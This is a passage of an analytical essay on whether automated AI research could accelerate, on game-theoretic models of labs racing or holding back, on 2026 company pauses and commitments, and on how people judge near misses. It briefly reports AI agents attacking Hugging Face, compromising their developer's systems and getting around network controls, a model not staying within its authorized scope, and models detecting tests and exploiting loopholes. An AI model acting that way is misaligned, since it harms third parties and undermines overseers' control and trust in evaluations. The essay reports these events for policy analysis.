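Suppose a company has automated all of its research and has a fixed number of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many automated researchers. If r is exactly 1, the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, the next doubling comes sooner, and if r is below 1, it comes later and progress gradually fades. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, the growth rate of software quality, A, is:

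g = c × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. The ratio r is λ divided by β, and growth speeds up as long as r is above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the average of these results to calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Without any acceleration, the same nine doublings would take over three years.

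The 17 months would begin only once research was fully automated, and the estimate assumes that r stays high and nothing else slows progress. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r includes values below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains that Ho and Whitfill credited to software may have come from hardware, which would make their estimate of r too high. Leaving out most improvements made after pretraining could make it too low. The formula also can't hold forever, since it implies unlimited progress within about 19 months.

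### What could hold it back

A company with a million automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu found that software improvements alone probably could not cause an intelligence explosion if the tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small tests reliably predict what will work at full scale, computing power would be much less of an obstacle. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is true. Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models, although companies can improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

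AI may also help with only part of the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts" that stall once the parts AI can't improve make up most of the cost, in line with Amdahl's law. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches very quickly, but its speed there is weak evidence of how it will do higher up.

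Money can relieve some of these shortages. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* describes a second feedback loop, in which better AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. Companies already spend their AI revenue on chips. This loop is slower than the software loop because chip factories and data centers take years to build. It is also much harder to hide from a government.

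Research might speed up only in fields where a computer can check the work, such as programming and mathematics. Officials responsible for computer security could then have very little time to respond, while those who approve medicines could have nearly as much as they do now.

### Is progress already feeding on itself?

AI can improve quickly without a strong feedback loop. Lermen combines two existing trends: the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, and the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight. Together they double effective computing power every 3.7 months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when:

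(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better software) > 1

They put the first factor at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed about 0.15. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

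Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. But they also believe that each point is becoming more valuable, so the most recent gains could be closer to the 15% threshold than the 9% average suggests.

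The index shows no takeoff so far. The best score began rising faster in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but has climbed at a fairly steady 14 points a year since that September. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate is just below that threshold. The index can differ from the Anthropic figures because it covers released models, while the models behind Anthropic's speed-up were internal.

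A rate of 1.9 would roughly halve the time institutions have, even if it never rose again. But it would not show that acceleration had become self-sustaining, which would require the rate to keep rising because the AI was getting better, without more staff or chips.

The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart that the programmer Willison (2026) posted on his blog. The chart shows how much OpenAI was willing to spend on agents, but not how many discoveries they made. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. The Decoder reported that six AI models made only small contributions when they started from an already highly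 optimized version and had up to $10,000 to spend on computing.

### When research might be fully automated

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It doubled about every seven months at first and, according to Chan and colleagues, has doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. If the faster trend continues, Chan and colleagues say, AI could complete research projects that take several months by mid-2028. However, METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so this forecast goes far beyond what those tasks can reliably measure. At a 50% success rate, people would also have many failed projects to find and fix.

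In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement, a view he calls "reluctant". His estimate fits with OpenAI's target of March 2028, although both come from people at companies whose value depends on rapid progress. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that some staff at AI companies thought their own jobs could plausibly be automated by the end of 2026. That now looks much too early, since Anthropic had not fully automated any measured area by August.

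Forecasters were more cautious when METR asked them in 2025 about the pace of progress. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. These answers don't directly contradict Clark's, because automated research could arrive in 2028 and then be slowed by a shortage of computing power. The forecasts are also over a year old.

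### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century's technological change taking place in ten years, while people and institutions still make decisions at their usual speed. On that timetable, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, and the period between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 to about eight months.

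The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, about 63 months later. If technology changed ten times as fast as usual, more than fifty years' worth of change would happen before a law that took that long could be enforced.

Time horizons give another way to measure the delay. In 63 months, they would double nine times at a rate of once every seven months, or about 16 times at a rate of once every four. If AI could do a one-minute task when the Commission made its proposal, then by the time enforcement began it could do about a day's work at the slower rate, or more than five months of full-time work at the faster one. The real trend was slower at first and then faster, so the right figure is somewhere in between.

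Legislators can also change a law while they are working on it. The original proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after systems such as ChatGPT showed why they might be needed. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the delay was about 44 months, or six to eleven doublings.

Danger need not double each time the length of tasks a model can complete doubles. Many of METR's tasks involve writing software, and a model that can write a program twice as long may be no more able to hurt anyone. The harm also depends on what the model can access, who is using it and how good the defenses are. But a single doubling could make a model much more dangerous. If a cyberattack takes an expert 12 hours, a model with an eight-hour horizon might seldom manage it, while one with a 16-hour horizon might often succeed. Some laws also stay useful longer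 than others. A rule that names a technique may be out of date within a year, but liability rules can apply to systems nobody had thought of.

### When officials have moved fast

Governments can act within days in an emergency. On September 16, 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve used an emergency power dating from 1932 to agree to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system on October 3, four days after the House of Representatives voted down an earlier version.

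In 2020 the United States authorized its first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Scientists had already studied related viruses and the vaccine technology for years, and Congress had created the emergency authorization procedure in 2004. Governments ordered doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped stages of testing normally done in sequence. The regulator still waited for results from a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers.

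| Official action | Time taken | Doublings at one every 7 months | Doublings at one every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | 9 | 16 |
| First US Covid-19 vaccine, from genome to authorization | 11 months | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| US financial rescue, from Lehman's bankruptcy to the new law | 18 days | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the fast cases, the danger was obvious, agencies already had staff who understood it, and much of the legal authority existed beforehand. The companies involved also wanted what the government was offering, such as a loan or permission to sell a vaccine. A government that ordered an AI company to stop a profitable project would meet much more resistance.

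Regulators have sometimes restrained an industry just as quickly. In March 2019 the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. The regulator already had the power to ground it, and the crash was public. But the first crash had occurred more than four months earlier, and the two had killed 346 people. If an automated research project went wrong inside a company, officials might not know about it or have the power to stop it. Amodei's proposed law would give them that power in advance, and embedded evaluators could help warn them.

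### Acting before the evidence is in

Policymakers who act too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts. They think that by 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow down or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They don't recommend any particular policy.

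Waiting may also not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed in a model that had passed every test. And if automated research began to accelerate sharply, there might be little time left to act once the proof was available.

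Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. Governments can then do the slow work, such as passing a law and hiring experts, before deciding whether to use the measures. If progress levels off, a government will have spent some money on reports and inspectors it didn't need. The larger risk is misuse, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except its favorite. Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible choices suggests starting with reporting and requiring stronger evidence before stopping anyone's research.

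### What to measure

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running these systems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports to officials and outside auditors, because current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

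A company could test whether computing power is holding research back by giving randomly chosen teams different numbers of researchers and different amounts of computing, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both doubled. If extra researchers would help very little without extra computing, then automating the researchers should not cause an explosion by itself.

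To measure how much each generation of AI helps, a company could randomly give some researchers the new model and others the old one, and compare the research they complete. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on Epoch's index, so the 15% threshold would apply directly to that pair. One result above 15% would prove little, because the new model might just be better at the easiest improvements. If several generations in a row passed the threshold at more than one company, and computing power was not limiting their research, institutions should plan on having months rather than years.

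## Whether competitors can hold back

A developer that found its research speeding up like this could slow down without waiting for any institution to act, but its decision would depend largely on what it expected its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this problem.

The table shows what two hypothetical companies, A and B, gain when each either holds back or races. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

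| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Competitors A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gains 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gains 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and gain 1 when they could have gained 3 by both holding back. A promise from B to hold back wouldn't help, because A does better by racing even if it believes the promise.

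Now suppose that racing is dangerous enough to hurt the racer too, so that a lone racer can expect to gain only 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Each company should now hold back if it expects its rival to do so, but should still race if it expects its rival to race. If B holds back with probability p, A gains 3p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, by racing. So A does better by holding back if p is more than one half.

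The more rivals a company has, the more it has to trust each of them before it holds back. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone who holds back. A company with one rival then has to think that rival more than 50% likely to hold back. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it has to think each of them more than 84% likely to hold back, and if it has nine, about 93%.

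Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that a company slowing down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. But a company that holds back alone does badly in an assurance game too. The difference is that in an assurance game a company would hold back if it were sure its rivals would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would press ahead anyway. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but he says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. That assurance would only matter in an assurance game, so companies that ask for it are in effect claiming to be in one.

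Companies would have a reason to claim this even if it were false. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains 1 if both race, but 4 if it persuades B to hold back and keeps racing itself. Companies' actions are therefore better evidence than their requests.

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can still hold back if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each of two companies holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A company that cheats gains 1 point in the current round and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the company values the next round at less than a third of the current one. According to Dasdan, this kind of cooperation requires patient players, a game with no end and actions that everyone can see. Automated research might meet none of these conditions. A company that expects to gain an unbeatable lead has no later rounds to worry about, and its rivals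 can't punish cheating they can't see inside its data centers.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that racing serves even the racer's own interest. One of their arguments is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If B holds back only until it sees A racing, A is choosing between 3, if both hold back, and 1, if both race.

### Racing to the precipice

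Companies also choose how much caution to give up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this choice with four main assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
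- The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI isn't safe, everyone gets 0.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. The number e is the enmity between them. At 0, nobody minds who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so it would get slightly less than s − Δ on average. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as Δ is at least s × e, so the safest the leader can be without losing is:

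s = Δ / e

If this comes to more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. In other words, a leader can afford caution only in proportion to its lead. Extra teams make the lead smaller, because the best of ten random draws is usually closer to the second best than the best of two is. Enmity makes the second team readier to gamble. If capability ranges from 0 to 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

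| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 82% |

The third result surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, both choose full safety, and the risk falls from 42% to zero. A team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to cut safety, because the cut probably wouldn't decide the race. Once it learns that a rival is just ahead or just behind, it knows that even a small cut could be decisive.

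This result applies to knowing how capable rivals are. Knowing whether they are keeping their promises can make restraint possible in an assurance game, where each side prefers to hold back if the others do. A public leaderboard of model scores could therefore speed up a race, while inspections could slow it down.

The percentages depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, whereas real companies choose more than once, can make agreements and may see a disaster coming. But the model helps explain why sensible people might accept very large risks. In the model, a team would rather win with a chance q of disaster than have a perfectly careful rival win, as long as q is smaller than e. So an official who thinks a rival's safe victory would be worth a fifth less than his own side's would accept up to a 20% chance of disaster to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*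 (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

People can also reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner has to share its gains, losing the race is less bad. In the two-team example, halving the enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%.

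### Later models

In *Racing to the Precipice* the disaster hits everyone equally. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume instead that the danger falls on whoever cuts corners. Careful developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1. Careless ones move at a higher speed, v, but each has a chance p of losing everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever approach is doing better. If the prize is large and close, there are three possible results:

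- If p is below 1 − 1/v, carelessness spreads, but the extra speed is worth the losses and developers are better off on average.
- If p is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), carelessness spreads even though everyone would do better by being careful.
- If p is higher still, care spreads without any rules.

If carelessness makes a developer 50% faster, the two boundaries are at risks of about 33% and 78%. Rules that force everyone to be careful help only between them. Below 33%, they would slow down useful work for too little gain, and above 78%, companies would be careful anyway. Some races therefore don't need such rules. But this conclusion applies best to dangers that fall on the developer, such as a ruined product or a break-in at its own data center. When carelessness can also harm people outside the race, the average benefit to developers leaves out some of the people affected.

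More recent models also include shared danger, but they differ on its effect. In one by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes, two firms choose how fast to advance toward a safety threshold that keeps rising. They can keep racing indefinitely if the risk of a common disaster is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder for them to sustain when they can't see each other's capabilities. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found such ignorance safer. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so each needs to know when the other has pulled ahead.

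*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players will race however large the catastrophe might be. If a disaster would hit a company whether or not it was the one racing, the danger doesn't affect its decision, which then depends only on the fear that a rival will get there first. A company in the assurance game reasons the same way once it is certain that its rival will race. If it thought the rival might hold back, its own choice would affect whether the disaster happened, and the danger would count again. Fear of AI is therefore not enough to stop a race when each company is certain the other will race.

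### Games and experiments

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies and decide, over several simulated years, what to research and how to treat their rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Races made the simulated world less stable, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

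This is useful evidence about which problems players run into, but weak evidence about how often real companies would run into them, because the designers wrote the rules, there was no comparison group, and the players had no money or country at stake.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) isolated the pressure of falling behind and found that it led to unsafe development. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), by Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero, found similar evidence among competitors with real prizes at stake. It studied professional weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. Lifters just behind the leaders took the biggest risks, while those much further back were more cautious. If AI developers behave the same way, the greatest concern is the company just behind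 the leader.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested what happens to trust as a group grows. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's pay depended partly on the lowest number chosen in the group. Everyone earned the most if they all picked 7, but a student who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 earned almost nothing. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there. When the same two students played together repeatedly, nearly all pairs eventually settled on 7. Frontier AI has more than two developers but fewer than 14, so these results are consistent with either outcome.

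An experiment on climate change comes closest to switching between the two payoff tables. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, gave groups of ten volunteers money that they could keep or contribute toward preventing a shared loss. When the groups knew exactly how much was needed, the threat of that loss turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and most groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the groups didn't know how much was needed, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation collapsed.

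This is discouraging for AI, since nobody knows at what capability level the danger starts, and a company can always hope that one more model will be safe. It also suggests that research on where the danger starts could make an agreement easier to reach as well as better designed.

### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between AI developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its expected severity over the next five years as joint highest, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

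The experts' average estimate was a 16.6% chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A very expensive accident from which the world fully recovered would count, so the figure is not an estimate of permanent disaster. Saeri and colleagues warn that these numbers summarize expert beliefs and are not measured frequencies.

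If companies and governments made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competition fell by more than half, to 7%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may think racing is easier to deal with than the capabilities themselves. But the survey did not specify these efforts. An expert who imagined an enforceable agreement between companies would expect less racing, and the study can't show whether companies would sign one.

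### Promises made in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models, report on their limits and protect them from theft. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point, so some of the 11 may have had good security that they didn't describe.

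In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each agreed to say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025, so most had kept the easy part of the promise, which was to publish. Obeying a framework is harder because it might make a company fall behind its competitors.

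Anthropic's record shows what can happen when a promise becomes hard to keep. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would never reach a level of danger it hadn't yet described. It released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by then the policy gave general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had published that revision, and a marked-up copy showed the change, but the main list of changes did not mention it.

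The same policy had also committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is much like the leader's behavior in *Racing to the Precipice*, where caution depends on having a lead it can give up.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, to say that it might lower its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce publicly what it was doing, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

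A company in an assurance game has no reason to hold back alone, so this clause makes sense for it. The clause could also discourage rivals from lowering their standards, if they knew they would lose their advantage by doing so. But if every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions slow that process, although OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

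### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI held back more in the summer of 2026 than its framework had suggested it would. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned frontier training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. The large training run resumed at the end of August.

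The pause did not lead its rivals to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released major models in the first week of September (The Business Index, *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up*, 2026). A few days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). By then OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position might give up less than usual by training fewer models.

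Altman wrote that companies could start giving the public confidence in their work without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, and that pacing was well worth its drawbacks. According to the Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

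Later in September, OpenAI paused training and some other uses of its most capable models after another agent got around its network controls. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

The commercial pressure on OpenAI then increased. By the end of November it had released GPT-6.2, which customers liked less than GPT-6. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The report attributes the shortfall to the new model's reception and does not mention the shelved one. But a company that is missing its revenue forecast, with a stock market listing ahead, will find it harder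 to delay another release.

Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June. In October Amodei said this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. On November 30 he announced the six-week delay to pretraining, from November to January. The National reported that he said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that more than 100 employees moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

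Amodei calls the six-week delay "substantial" because leads in AI are short. An American company is seldom more than a few months ahead of its domestic rivals, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. The 14-day wait sets the company back much less for now.

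Tech Trenches' skeptical article *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and can go ahead during the 14 days. However, the company had told investors in its October share offering documents that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move something.

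Companies kept releasing new products despite the delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Google made four Gemini 4 releases that same autumn. Anthropic had delayed only the release of Mythos, and could still use the model for its own research during those months.

Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for its restraint. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported, though index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major set of indexes. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Two months earlier, AI stocks had fallen after the heads of the leading companies called for a general slowdown.

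### Which game are they playing?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, no company would hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic both did, and gave something up to do so. The assurance game doesn't fully explain their conduct either. A company in that game should race whenever it expects its rivals to race, and neither company had good reason to expect its rivals to stop.

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is the danger to OpenAI itself. Its agents had compromised its own research systems, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, which would have harmed customers too. A company that repairs its research systems or withholds a faulty product isn't necessarily sacrificing anything for the public. Han and colleagues' model predicts this kind of caution when carelessness is likely enough to hurt the careless developer. It does not predict the same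 caution when most of the harm would fall on other people.

By Amodei's account, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so this explanation fits it less well. *Racing to the Precipice* offers a better one, in which a leader can use part of its lead for safety. The February change to Anthropic's policy also fits that explanation, because it made the company's willingness to pause depend on having a lead. If this is the right explanation, Anthropic's restraint will shrink as its rivals catch up, which is also when the race will be most dangerous. Amodei might instead be willing to give up some advantage for safety, as he says he is, but a six-week delay by a company with a lead doesn't show how far he would go.

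The best evidence for an assurance game is that OpenAI followed Anthropic in committing to embedded evaluators, which is a smaller sacrifice than delaying training. Mowshowitz praises this example, although he says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised. No rival had matched the training delay by the start of December. So there is some sign that companies will copy each other's restraint when it requires little sacrifice, but none yet that they will do so when it means losing weeks of progress.

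The numbers in the payoff tables can also change. A company that expects a disaster to hurt it badly gains less from racing alone, and inspections it trusts would raise its estimate of p. Companies could also hold back in small steps. If Anthropic and Google each agreed to delay a training run by a week, and to add another week only after confirming that the other had waited, neither could lose more than about a week by trusting the other. This wouldn't protect them from a third company that refused to join.

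Anthropic plans to begin pretraining in January, and its rivals' actions before then should be a better test of whether they can hold back than their statements. If one of them delays a comparable training run because Anthropic did, that would be strong evidence that one company's restraint can lead others to hold back without a law. If they use the six weeks to catch up, companies will have good reason to expect that the next one to hold back will also do so alone.

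## Whether governments act on warnings before a disaster

If companies can't count on each other to hold back, a government can require all of them to. To do so before a disaster, it has to act on warnings. The clearest warnings are near misses, events that could have caused great harm and did not. But people who escape harm by luck often conclude that they were safe all along.

### How people judge a lucky escape

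*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a fictional space mission who had cut safety checks to meet a deadline. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that a flaw ruined it, and some that the flaw appeared but the spacecraft survived by chance. The manager made the same decisions in every version. People rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure.

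In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to keep a Mars rover moving in bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

It is rational to worry somewhat less after escaping a disaster. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch has either a 10% or a 50% chance of disaster and considers the two equally likely, so her average estimate is 30%. After one safe launch, Bayes' rule lowers the average to about 24%. But a near miss also reveals a flaw, which can raise the estimate by more than the safe outcome lowers it. NASA learned this from the space shuttle, whose fuel tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of it damaged Columbia's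 wing, and all seven astronauts died.

People don't always relax after a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and fewer when they saw it as one that almost did. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of real evacuations in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. The study found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha made people ignore the warning about Fran.

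Leaders can influence how people see a near miss. Researchers who studied records of problems on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

These studies are about individuals and one agency. Governments have an advantage over both because they include opposition politicians and prosecutors who can gain by calling a lucky escape a failure.

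### What gets an issue onto the agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay attention to a problem. His book *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that heavier damage and more news coverage generally went with more attention to the problem, but that the response differed greatly between types of disaster. After earthquakes, the debate was mostly about reducing future damage, while after hurricanes it was mostly about relief. According to Mowl's summary of the book, Birkland credits this difference to a broad and cohesive coalition of people who worked on earthquake safety.

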